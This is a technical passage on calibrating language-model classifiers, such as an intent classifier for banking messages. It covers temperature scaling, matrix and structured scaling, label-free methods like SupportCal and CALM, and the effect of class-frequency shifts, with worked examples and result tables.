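Asking a separate yes/no question about each option also changes the results. On data sets where a text can have several labels, Jev answered one such question per label and gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9 per cent, but only 4.1 per cent of the labels applied. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) also found that Jev gave different probabilities in yes/no questions and in choices from a list for events that should have been equally probable. But Tang and Zheng cite a simulation of human populations in which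 asking separate questions and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one gave much better calibration than asking for a single choice.

ECE also depends on the bins and on which score is sorted into them. For yes/no questions about each option, *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* reports an ECE of 0.03 to 0.09. Between 46 and 78 per cent of the answers were in the bin from 0 to 0.1, and nearly all of these were about wrong options that were easy to rule out. Without that bin, the ECE was 0.08 to 0.18, which is a better guide for someone who acts on probabilities in the middle of the range. *Intern-Decision* computed Jev's ECE from a separate "confidence" score instead of the highest probability, so the result is not comparable with the others. For the puzzle with three doors, Jev's confidence score was 0.63 and its highest probability was 0.82.

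Finally, some of the apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the reference labels. The labels in the Emotion data set, where Jev's ECE was 0.279, come from hashtags and are often wrong. If a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 and a random 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy will be about 73 per cent and its ECE about 0.17.

Labels can also follow a convention that the class names don't convey. In GoEmotions, one of the data sets that Piccolo and colleagues used, "joy" combines many positive emotions. Jev classified 306 of the 2,034 "joy" texts as anger, while an encoder that had learned the convention from the training data classified 126 that way. A bank's own intents may follow similar conventions, so describing each intent in the prompt could improve both accuracy and measured calibration.

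## Correcting confidence with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

new probabilities = softmax(z / T),

where z is the list of logits. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A higher one moves the probabilities closer together, and as T grows they all approach 1/K, where K is the number of classes. A lower one moves them apart, and as T approaches 0 the most likely class gets all the probability.

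Someone who has only the probabilities can raise each one to the power 1/T and divide by the total. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this gives the same result. The logarithm of a probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for all classes, and the softmax ignores such a number. With T = 2, the power is a square root:

| Original probability | Square root | New probability |
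|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.949 | 0.684 |
| 0.07 | 0.265 | 0.191 |
| 0.03 | 0.173 | 0.125 |
| Total | 1.386 | 1.000 |

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. *Intern-Decision* reports that applying a temperature to its largest model lowered the ECE from 0.133 to 0.065, while the same 82 of 111 answers were correct.

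However, temperature scaling can change the order of the messages by confidence if there are three or more classes. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence of a message with class probabilities (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) from 0.60 to 0.46, and that of a message with (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) from 0.55 to 0.49, so the second message now ranks higher. The AUROC can therefore rise or fall slightly, though not with two classes, where the order stays the same.

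Language models also have a sampling temperature, which uses the same formula to control how random the generated text is. Users choose it by trial and error, and it applies to the whole vocabulary at every token. Temperature scaling instead fits its temperature to labelled examples and applies it once, to the class scores. Setting the sampling temperature to 0 makes answers more repeatable but does not improve calibration.

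The distinction matters for class names with several tokens. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which raising the temperature at each token sometimes makes the whole output less uncertain. To recalibrate such a classifier, one should first add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each class name, then divide the totals by T.

### Fitting the temperature

1. Collect a calibration set of labelled messages and save the model's logits, or its unrounded probabilities, for every class.
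2. Compute the NLL on this set for different values of T and keep the value with the lowest NLL.
3. Apply that temperature to a separate test set and compare the NLL and ECE before and after.

Suppose a model gives every message the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, with the 0.90 going to different classes for different messages. The model is right 70 per cent of the time, and its errors are split evenly between the other two classes. The highest probability is 18 times each of the others, and a temperature of T changes this ratio to 18^(1/T). To match the true frequencies of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, the ratio must be 0.70/0.15, or about 4.67. This gives T = ln 18 / ln 4.67, or about 1.88, which lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.70.

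| T | Confidence | Observed NLL | NLL if the probabilities were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 1.88 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The correction is perfect here only because every message has the same three probabilities. Real data has many different probability vectors, so a single temperature is a compromise among them.

Confidence thresholds have to be chosen again after the correction. With T = 1.88 and the remaining probability split equally between two other classes, a new confidence of 0.90 corresponds to an original confidence of about 0.991. A bank that kept its old threshold of 0.90 would pass many more messages to its staff.

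Searching for the temperature takes very little computing. *Lev-3B* (2026), which introduces a decision model for computer logs, tries 121 values between 0.25 and 4. The widely used Python library scikit-learn includes temperature scaling as a calibration method.

### What the best temperature satisfies

The fit is easy because the NLL is convex in 1/T, which means that its curve has no false minima where a search could get stuck. Writing β for 1/T, the NLL of one message is

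log Σ_k exp(β z_k) − β z_y,

where z_y is the logit of the true class. Mattei and Loureiro show that the second derivative of this expression is the variance of the logits, weighted by the new probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the curve never bends downwards. The same holds for the average over all messages.

The slope of the NLL is zero at its minimum. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this happens when the observed NLL equals the NLL expected if the temperature-scaled probabilities were true. The last two columns of the table show that the observed NLL is more than twice the expected NLL at T = 1, and that the two are equal at T = 1.88.

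This condition concerns the average over the whole calibration set, so it doesn't guarantee that accuracy matches confidence at each confidence level. Mattei and Loureiro also describe an alternative by Clarté and colleagues, who choose the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy. In the example, both methods give a temperature of 1.88.

If the calibration set contains no errors, T cannot be fitted properly. The true class always has the highest logit, so lowering T always raises its probability, and the NLL keeps falling as T approaches 0. In that limit, every future answer would get a confidence of 1. This can easily happen with a small set, because a model with 95 per cent accuracy has a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 messages in a row right.

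A simple safeguard is to require T to be at least 1, so that the correction can't raise confidence, but this leaves an underconfident model underconfident. Geuter and colleagues do this, although many of the temperatures they fitted for their trained Qwen models were below 1. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a form of Laplace smoothing, which keeps probabilities from being exactly 0 or 1.

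The fitted temperature can also grow without limit. If the true class's logit is on average no higher than the mean logit of all the classes, the NLL keeps falling as T grows. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), several fits on social-science tasks reached the upper limit of the temperature search because the models' confidence carried little information. Anyone who gets a temperature at the edge of the search range should examine the model more closely before using the correction.

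### Why a temperature never changes the prediction

A more general correction replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b contains an offset for each class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this form that never changes a prediction.

Adjusting the logit of a single class can change the prediction. Adding 0.5 to the logit of "pending transfer" does so whenever that class was behind by less than 0.5. Doubling a logit can do the same. If the logits are −1 for transfer timing and −1.5 for pending transfer, doubling the first gives −2, and pending transfer moves ahead. The only additions that are sure to preserve the prediction raise every logit by the same amount, and these leave the softmax probabilities unchanged.

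A linear method with more parameters can therefore change some predictions, which may raise or lower accuracy. A more flexible method that leaves all predictions unchanged must be nonlinear.

### Why the fit uses NLL

Temperature scaling minimises the NLL, even though the aim is usually a lower ECE, because the ECE has drawbacks as an objective. It depends on the bins and jumps when a confidence crosses a bin edge, so it can have many small local minima as the temperature varies. It also ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. On a small calibration set, a temperature may have the lowest ECE only by chance.

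The NLL doesn't require bins, and it uses the probability of the true class even when the prediction is wrong. It is also strictly proper, so the most that recalibration can reduce it is a measure of calibration error. V-ECE is based on this idea. In the worked example, temperature scaling achieves the full reduction, lowering the NLL from 0.97 to 0.82.

In some cases, it hardly matters whether the temperature is chosen to minimize ECE or NLL. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) rescaled the decision model Laya's probabilities on 270 questions with twelve options each. ECE was lowest at a temperature of 4.32 and NLL at 4.04.

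However, a lower NLL doesn't guarantee a lower ECE. Khan and Misri fitted one temperature for Laya to all 1,065 of their questions. The NLL of its confidence fell from 0.694 to 0.660, but the ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173. Laya was very overconfident on questions with long lists of options, which needed a temperature of 4.20, and slightly underconfident on those with three to five options, which needed 0.75. The single temperature of 2.43 was too low for the first group and too high for the second.

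The long lists probably had so much influence because a very confident error adds far more to the NLL than a slightly low confidence. Fitting a separate temperature for each type of question lowered the ECE to 0.039. It is therefore worth checking whether the signed gap has the same sign for each type before fitting one temperature to mixed questions.

### Results since 2017

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017. They knew of no earlier use of it for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test probabilities for two classes.

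Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of network and data set, 15 with images and four with text. It lowered the ECE, measured with 15 bins, in all but one case.

| Data set | Network | Calibration items | Test items | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | ResNet-110 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts, 20 classes) | Deep averaging network | 2,259 | 7,528 | 8.02% | 4.11% |
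| Reuters (news, 8 classes) | Deep averaging network | 1,097 | 2,189 | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The remaining error on CIFAR-100 is small enough to be due to chance. The error on 20 Newsgroups is too large for that, because the noise floor for a test set of that size is below 2 per cent, so a single temperature was too simple to correct this network fully. The Reuters network classified 97 per cent of the articles correctly and was already well calibrated. Its ECE rose by 0.06 percentage points after scaling, equivalent to about one article in the test set.

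These networks are much older and smaller than today's language models, but researchers still use temperature scaling on newer classifiers. In AnyJev, for example, Zhang and colleagues combine it with a correction for the label prior. *XDecideBench* (2026) tested language models on MASSIVE, a multilingual collection of voice assistant requests. A single temperature fitted on English requests reduced the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B from between 0.124 and 0.254 to between 0.027 and 0.087.

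A temperature can also correct a model that only states its confidence c in the predicted class. The calculation treats "correct" and "incorrect" as two classes, so the new confidence is

c^(1/T) / (c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T)).

With T = 2, a stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) used this version, and Llama 4 Scout's median ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.060. But this version can't lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so if a model is right on only 40 per cent of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence, no temperature will correct that. Scaling the full probabilities of a classifier with many classes might.

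### Probabilities of zero and missing labels

A probability of exactly 0 stays 0 at every temperature. This is a common problem with Jev, which rounds its probabilities to two decimals. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Jev's answers put 1.00 on one option, and no temperature can change them. If the true class has a probability of 0, the NLL is infinite at every temperature, so minimising it cannot select one. According to Islam (2026) in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, the true class had a probability of 0 for 6.2 per cent of the 1,232 BANKING77 messages in a test by the consultancy Verne.

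The usual fix is to replace each zero with a small number, but the choice of number affects the fitted temperature. Khan and Misri's probabilities had four decimal places, and 99 per cent of the questions with long lists had at least one zero. The table gives the temperature they fitted for these questions with each of three replacements.

| Replacement for zero | Fitted T |
|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 4.20 |
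| 0.000001 | 2.84 |
| 0.00005 | 2.25 |

A smaller replacement makes errors look more extreme, which raises the fitted temperature. The higher temperature offset the smaller replacement, so the calibration error after the correction was almost the same each time. This works only if the software uses the same replacement for new messages as for the fit.

Replacing zeros with half the rounding step, as in the last row of the table, can fail on long lists with coarse rounding. With two decimals, each zero becomes 0.005. If one of 77 intents has a probability of 1.00 and the other 76 have 0.00, the replacements add up to 0.38, and renormalizing cuts the confidence to 0.72 before any temperature is applied. Saving the logits is better wherever the model provides them.

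Temperature scaling should also come before any rounding. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* found that many different confidences above 0.99 became identical when rounded to four decimals, so a threshold could not separate them. Applying a temperature before rounding spread them out. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of items it could answer with at most 5 per cent errors rose from 0–5 per cent to 63–75 per cent. With unrounded confidences, the temperature would have made no difference to that share.

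Services that return only the most likely tokens cause a similar problem. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to choose a rating from six digits, but OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and some digits were missing. The researchers gave each missing digit the lowest probability on the list, which is the most it could have had, since a more likely token would have been listed. Using a probability of almost zero instead barely changed their results.

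Six labels are an easy case, but with 77 labels, a list of 20 tokens would omit at least 57. If the smallest listed probability is 0.001, the missing labels could have a total probability anywhere from 0 to 0.057, or higher if more than 57 are missing. Fitting the temperature once with each missing label at 0 and once with each at 0.001 shows how much the corrected confidence depends on the missing probabilities. If the two results differ much, the list is too short for label scoring.

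### How many labels the fit needs

The worked example gives a rough idea of the number. In that example, the fitted confidence equals the accuracy on the calibration set, so the fit is as uncertain as that accuracy.

| Calibration messages | Standard error of the confidence | Likely range of T |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.065 | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| 400 | 0.023 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

Even with only 50 labelled messages, the correction would almost certainly reduce the original gap of 0.20, but would typically leave a gap of about 0.05. Reducing that to 0.02 takes about 300 messages. A very accurate model needs more labels for a stable temperature because the fit depends heavily on the model's errors, and 50 messages at 95 per cent accuracy contain only two or three errors.

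In experiments, a few dozen labels brought most of the benefit. Khan and Misri sorted their questions into four groups by type and number of options, and averaged the ECE over the groups. The average was 0.143 before the correction, 0.089 with temperatures fitted on 10 questions per group, and 0.078 with up to 320. Islam's test is closest to a bank's situation because it used BANKING77 with all 77 intents. One temperature fitted on 50 labels lowered Jev's median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058. This test comes from a company's blog and covers one model. Part of the remaining error is also due to chance, which could hide a small benefit from the extra labels.

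More labels clearly helped in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026). An image classifier's ECE on 5,000 test pictures was 0.024 with 250 labeled calibration pictures and 0.011 with 5,000. The two results are compatible, because a difference of 0.013 matters only to someone who needs very good calibration and has a test set large enough to detect it.

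Studies of yes/no questions show a similar pattern for Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset. In *MedJev* (2026), 50 labels lowered the ECE for predicting deaths in hospital from 0.286 to about 0.03. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) found that about 50 randomly chosen labels were nearly enough for one collection of emotional texts. Another collection needed more, because small samples often contained no examples of the rarer emotions. This is less of a problem for temperature scaling, because all the classes share one temperature.

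Some theory also supports simple corrections. In *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, Li and Yang (2026) found that, for yes/no questions, the squared error of a constant offset can shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of labels, but that of an arbitrary increasing curve can shrink only as n^(−2/3). With 100 labels, these rates are 0.01 and about 0.05, ignoring constant factors. Their result does not cover temperature scaling, but a temperature is also a single number, so it probably behaves more like the offset.

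A bank with one kind of question can reasonably start with 50 to 100 labelled messages if the model is badly overconfident. A few hundred are better if the bank relies on the exact confidence values. Each additional temperature, such as one for another kind of question, needs its own labels.

### Keeping the fit and the test apart

In the worked example, the ECE on the calibration set would be exactly zero after the fit, even with only 50 messages, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on new messages would be about 0.05.

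With more data, the difference between ECE on the questions used for the fit and ECE on other questions is much smaller for a temperature than for flexible methods. Averaged over their four groups, Khan and Misri measured an ECE with temperature scaling of 0.074 on the fitting questions and 0.073 on others. For isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve with many steps, the figures were 0.000 and 0.108.

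If labels are too scarce for two sets, cross-fitting lets each message be used both to fit the temperature and to test it. Khan and Misri split their data into five parts, as V-ECE does, so that each question's confidence came from a fit that had not used its label. For live messages, one would fit a final temperature on all the data.

Related messages should go in the same set when the data is split into calibration and test sets. If a customer writes three times about one failed transfer, a random split may put two messages in the calibration set and one in the test set, which makes the test too easy. *Lev-3B* avoids this by assigning each group of related records to a single set.

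## Corrections with more parameters or without labels

A single temperature treats all classes alike, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about one class and calibrated about another. Suppose a model chooses between classes A and B, always with a confidence of 0.9, and predicts each for half the messages. Its A predictions are right 70 per cent of the time and its B predictions 90 per cent. The best temperature lowers every confidence to 0.8, the overall accuracy. The ECE falls from 0.10 to zero, but the model is now overconfident by 0.1 when it predicts A and underconfident by 0.1 when it predicts B. The gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the two predicted classes, stays at 0.1.

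Adding an offset solves the problem. Let L be the logit of A minus the logit of B, which is 2.20 for the A predictions and −2.20 for the B predictions. The values that match the true frequencies are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, and the line 0.69L − 0.67 gives both. But this line also changes the predicted class from A to B for every message whose original probability for A was between 0.50 and 0.73. For example, a probability of 0.60 for A becomes 0.40.

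### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

The table compares temperature scaling with the main alternatives. In it, z is the list of logits, p is the list of probabilities and K is the number of classes.

| Method | New probabilities | Parameters | With 77 classes | Can change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax(z/T) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Vector scaling | softmax of a(k)z(k) + b(k) | 2K | 154 | Yes |
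| Matrix scaling | softmax(Wz + b) | K(K + 1) | 6,006 | Yes |
| Dirichlet calibration | softmax(W log p + b) | K(K + 1) | 6,006 | Yes |
| Histogram binning, ten bins per class | Class share in each bin, rescaled | 10K | 770 | Yes |
| Isotonic regression per class | Rising step curve, rescaled | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Yes |

Vector scaling gives each class its own scale a(k) and offset b(k). The offset can serve as a label-prior correction, but it is fitted to labelled messages, so the method doesn't have to assume that all classes are equally common.

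In matrix scaling, each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus an offset, so the score for "transfer timing" can depend on the logit for "pending transfer". Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the same formula to log-probabilities. It also penalises large offsets and large weights between different classes.

### Binning and isotonic regression

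Histogram binning and isotonic regression correct one probability at a time, so with more than two classes, each class needs its own correction, fitted against all the others. Suppose the classifier gave "pending transfer" a probability between 0.2 and 0.3 for 200 calibration messages, and 30 of them belonged to that class. Histogram binning then changes the probability of "pending transfer" to 0.15 for every new message in that bin. Isotonic regression instead takes the corrected probability from the rising step curve in the isotonic diagram.

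The corrected values for one message rarely sum to one, so the last step is to divide them by their total. This turns 0.70, 0.30 and 0.25 into 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20. Even if each value was right on average for its own class, the rescaled values may not be.

Equal-count bins work very badly with long lists of classes. With ten bins, the top bin for each intent holds a tenth of the messages. If 77 intents are equally common, only one message in 77 belongs to a given intent, so messages with that intent make up at most 10/77, or 0.13, of its top bin. On average, a message falls in the top bin for 7.7 intents, and the correction gives all of them similar probabilities, even if the model scored one much higher than the others.

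### Keeping matrix scaling from overfitting

Matrix scaling has 78 parameters for each of the 77 intents, while a calibration set of 1,000 banking messages has about 13 messages per intent. With so few messages, matrix scaling can easily fit chance patterns. According to Mattei and Loureiro, this is part of why Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling better in practice.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, keep all the parameters but penalise them according to the amount of data:

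1. Fit a temperature and rescale the logits with it. Without this step, the same penalty would have a different effect on confident and unconfident models.
2. Write the matrix as the identity matrix plus a change v(k) to each class's own scale and a set M of weights between different classes. If v, M and the offsets b are all zero, the result is plain temperature scaling.
3. Minimise the NLL plus a penalty on the size of each of the three groups. The strength of a penalty is proportional to (parameters in the group)^ρ / n^τ, where n is the number of calibration messages.

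If both exponents are 1 and n is 1,000, the factor for 77 classes is 0.077 for v and b but 5.85 for M, which has 5,852 weights. The method therefore stays close to temperature scaling when there are few labels. As the calibration set grows, the penalties weaken, and the method can adjust first individual classes and then the relations between them. Leaving out M gives structured vector scaling, which has only 2K parameters besides the temperature.

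The paper also gives a theoretical reason why one temperature may be too simple. Suppose the logit L has a normal distribution in each of two classes, with standard deviations s₁ and s₀. By Bayes' theorem, the correct log-odds include the term ½(1/s₀² − 1/s₁²)L², which disappears only if the standard deviations are equal. Neither temperature scaling nor a straight-line fit can produce that term. Quadratic scaling adds an L² term and is practical for two classes, but for 77 classes the full version would have 462,539 parameters, so Berta and colleagues went no further than matrix scaling.

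### What CalArena found

The same researchers later compared these methods on a much larger scale in *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026). They assembled 1,791 experiments, each with one model's predictions on one data set. There were two classes in 1,159 experiments and more than two in the other 632.

Their main measure is the fall in the Brier score on the test set. A correction can't improve the model's ability to tell inputs apart, so any real fall in the score must come from better calibration, and any loss of useful information counts against the method. They rank the methods by win rate, which is the share of competing methods that a method beats in an experiment, averaged over experiments. They also report ECE with 15 bins, but don't rank by it because it can favour the wrong method.

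With two classes, the best methods on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling of the logits (a slope and an offset) and beta calibration. With more classes, structured matrix scaling did best, followed by structured vector scaling and plain vector scaling. Ordinary matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improved on a single temperature. The table gives average changes for the 20 image experiments with between three and a few hundred classes. A negative fall means the score got worse.

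| Correction | Fall in Brier score | Fall in ECE | Accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | 0.089 | +0.8 |
| Vector scaling | 0.048 | 0.085 | +0.6 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.042 | 0.073 | +0.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.001 | 0.031 | −1.3 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.051 | 0.067 | −10.9 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.101 | −0.042 | −4.4 |

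Structured matrix scaling reduced the ECE by only 0.003 more than a single temperature did. Its larger advantage in Brier score comes from the probabilities of classes other than the predicted one and from slightly better predictions. It would therefore add little for someone who needs only calibrated confidence, but might be more useful to someone who uses the whole probability vector.

The ranking changes again with 1,000 classes. Berta and colleagues left out matrix methods, which would need about a million parameters. Ensemble temperature scaling had the best Brier scores. It takes a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled probabilities and the uniform probability 1/K. It has three free parameters and never changed a prediction in these tests. Plain temperature scaling had slightly worse Brier scores but lowered the NLL more. Histogram binning with equal-count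 bins cut accuracy by 74 percentage points but still lowered the ECE by 0.028, because confidence fell sharply too.

In 520 experiments on tabular data, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 0.0045 but raised the NLL by 0.14. The NLL probably rose because isotonic regression can give a class a probability of exactly zero, which greatly increases the NLL when that class is correct.

Sometimes there is little to correct. On 84 multiclass experiments with newer tabular models, the best method lowered the Brier score by only 0.0003.

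CalArena contains no language models. About 98 per cent of its experiments use tabular data and the rest use images, so applying its ranking to language models is an inference. The inference is reasonable for a bank with a fixed list of intents, because the corrections use only probabilities and labels. It doesn't extend to a decision model that receives different options with each request, because a scale fitted for one class, such as "pending transfer", is no use for a class that was not in the calibration set.

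On the 1,000-class images, vector scaling worked much worse on raw logits than on log-probabilities, which matters for label scoring. Adding a constant to all the logits of one input doesn't change the softmax, but vector scaling multiplies that constant by a different a(k) for each class, so it affects the result. Applying vector scaling to the logarithms of the normalised class probabilities avoids this.

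The results for two classes are also useful with more classes, because one can apply Platt scaling or beta calibration to the confidence alone, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the two classes. This doesn't change any predicted label. Unlike a temperature, it can also correct the confidences when the reliability diagram is flat. For example, a slope of 0 and an offset of 0.85 in Platt scaling replace every confidence with 0.70.

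### Temperatures predicted from the input

Fitting a temperature normally requires labels for each new task. Two methods from 2024 tried to predict it instead. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) trained a small neural network on several labelled tasks. The network takes the language model's internal representation of a prompt as input and outputs a temperature. For a new task, the user runs the network on unlabelled prompts and averages its outputs to get one temperature for the task. A network trained with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version.

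*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that predicts a separate temperature for every token, and reports improvements of 10 to 50 per cent over earlier methods on three benchmarks. The method doesn't change the predicted class when each label is a single token, because all the labels for a message share one temperature. It could change the class when names are longer, because each token in a name has its own temperature.

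Shen and colleagues found that one temperature per data set calibrated language models better than one per input, even though the latter is more flexible. Both methods need labelled data from other tasks, and Thermometer works only if the new task resembles the ones it was trained on. Thermometer also needs access to the model's internal representations, which online services don't usually provide.

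### SupportCal

*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels. It relies on the finding that a pretrained model is often better calibrated than the same model after post-training. It fits the post-trained model's temperature in the usual way, but with the pretrained model's probabilities in place of the true labels.

However, the two models sometimes predict different classes. If the post-trained model gives "transfer timing" a high probability but the pretrained model ranks "pending transfer" first, changing the temperature can't change the post-trained model's ranking. The closest match is a flatter set of probabilities, so fitting on many such messages makes the temperature too high. An earlier method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only on messages where both models predict the same class.

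SupportCal keeps the other messages but gives them less weight. The weight has two factors:

- The pretrained model's probability for the post-trained model's choice, divided by its highest probability. If it gives "transfer timing" 0.4 and "pending transfer" 0.5, this factor is 0.8.
- The average of the same ratio over one or more other pretrained models. With two models whose ratios are 1.0 and 0.5, this factor is 0.75.

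The message in this example gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, compared with 1 for a message on which the two models agree.

The tests covered post-trained models with 4 to 34 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The table gives the average ECE with ten bins.

| Data set | Models | Before | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 12 | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
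| MathQA (mathematical word problems) | 7 | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |
| TweetEval (sentiment, three classes) | 6 | Not reported | 0.166 | 0.151 |

Most of the improvement on the exam questions came from using the pretrained model, and the weights added a little more. The remaining error was about three times as large on sentiment classification, the task closest to sorting customers' messages. Without a figure for the uncorrected models, it is unclear how much the method helped there.

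Averaging predictions over rotations of the option list, a simpler approach that needs no labels, gave a lower ECE than SupportCal for three of the seven models on MathQA, including 0.021 against 0.074 for Qwen2.5-32B. Its average ECE over the seven models, however, was 0.075.

Luo and colleagues did not compare SupportCal with a temperature fitted on labels, so a bank can't learn from their study whether labelling 50 messages would work better. The method also assumes that the pretrained model's uncertainty is appropriate for the post-trained model. If post-training raises accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent, matching the pretrained model's confidence could leave the post-trained model underconfident. The other pretrained models don't provide independent evidence, because SupportCal selects the ones that most support the post-trained model's choices.

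### Changing the model during training

Jin and colleagues change the language model itself. Their method, CALM, tries to make it calibrated on tasks for which there are no labels, and it uses bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another:

- The inner problem is ordinary training. It adjusts the model's weights to minimise the NLL on labelled examples.
- The outer problem adjusts a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. It maximises the entropy of the predictions on held-out inputs, on condition that the weights still solve the inner problem.

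Entropy is the expected NLL if the model's probabilities were true, so it is higher when the probabilities are more even. Solving the two problems exactly would take too much computation for a large model. CALM instead runs 20 ordinary training steps to estimate how far the weights are from solving the inner problem. It then updates everything together in a direction that raises entropy and reduces that distance.

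Jin and colleagues tested four preference-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. In the table, "other data" means they trained CALM or fitted the temperature on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and "same kind" means they used questions like those in the test. All figures are ECEs.

| Model | Before | Temperature, other data | CALM, other data | Temperature, same kind | CALM, same kind |
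|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

With other data, CALM beat temperature scaling on three of the four models. For Llama-3.1, the temperature fitted on Alpaca was 0.53, which raised the model's confidence, although calibrating it on the test questions required a temperature of about 2.18. But a temperature fitted on the same kind of questions as the test beat CALM on all four models, whichever data CALM used. Fitting that temperature also took less than a minute, compared with about two hours to train CALM on one graphics processor.

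CALM's results varied a lot for two of the models. Over three training runs with other data, Mistral-7B's ECE averaged 0.149, with a standard deviation of 0.121. Its accuracy also fell from 59.8 to 51.6 per cent in the run shown in the table.

Raising entropy improves calibration only if the model is overconfident, and the outer problem has no stopping criterion. Jin and colleagues chose the training settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy above 80 per cent of its original level. This requires some labelled questions, and if these were the test questions, the reported ECEs are too low.

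### Choosing a method

The number of labels per class is the main limit on class-specific corrections. At an accuracy of about 80 per cent, estimating the accuracy of predictions for one class with a standard error of 0.04 takes 100 labelled predictions of that class. That means about 500 labels for five topics but 7,700 for 77 intents, so most users with many classes should start with a single temperature.

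| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| No labels, and the model is available only through an online service | Label at least 50 messages and fit a temperature |
| No labels yet, but the model and its pretrained version are both available | SupportCal as a temporary measure, until there are labels to check it |
| 50 to a few hundred labels | One temperature |
| A few hundred labels, and the reliability diagram is flat or crosses the diagonal | Platt scaling or beta calibration of the confidence |
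| About 100 labels per class, and up to about 100 classes | Structured matrix scaling |
| Hundreds of classes or more | Temperature scaling, its ensemble version or structured vector scaling |
| Options that change with each request | One temperature, or one for each type of question |

Temperature scaling, its ensemble version and corrections of the confidence alone all leave the predictions unchanged. Class-specific methods can change them, but a bank that uses one can keep the original label and report that label's corrected probability. For some messages, another intent will then have a higher probability than the one shown.

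Training methods such as CALM are mainly useful to someone already fine-tuning a model for many tasks who can't collect labels for each. For one task, it is worth comparing any richer correction with a single temperature on the same held-out messages, using the Brier score and accuracy. If the difference could be due to chance, the temperature is the better choice because it has less room to overfit.

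## Using the probabilities on new data and with disputed labels

A model can be calibrated on one collection of messages and miscalibrated on another. Calibration compares its probabilities with how often each class occurs, and that frequency depends on who is sending the messages and why. In Piccolo and colleagues' test, for example, a temperature fitted on one data set helped much less on others.

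### When class frequencies change

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank where complaints rise from one in ten messages to four in ten after a service outage. Suppose the bank uses three classes and, before the outage, its model gave each of 300 messages a probability of 0.20 for complaint, 0.70 for transfer timing and 0.10 for card not working. Suppose also that those messages belonged to the classes in exactly those proportions.

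| Class | Share of all messages before | Share after | Messages with this output before | After | Correct probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complaint | 10% | 40% | 60 | 240 | 0.60 |
| transfer timing | 60% | 40% | 210 | 140 | 0.35 |
| card not working | 30% | 20% | 30 | 20 | 0.05 |

If the total number of messages stays the same, the bank now gets four times as many complaints and two thirds as many other messages. The model still predicts transfer timing with 0.70 confidence for these messages, but it is right only 35 per cent of the time.

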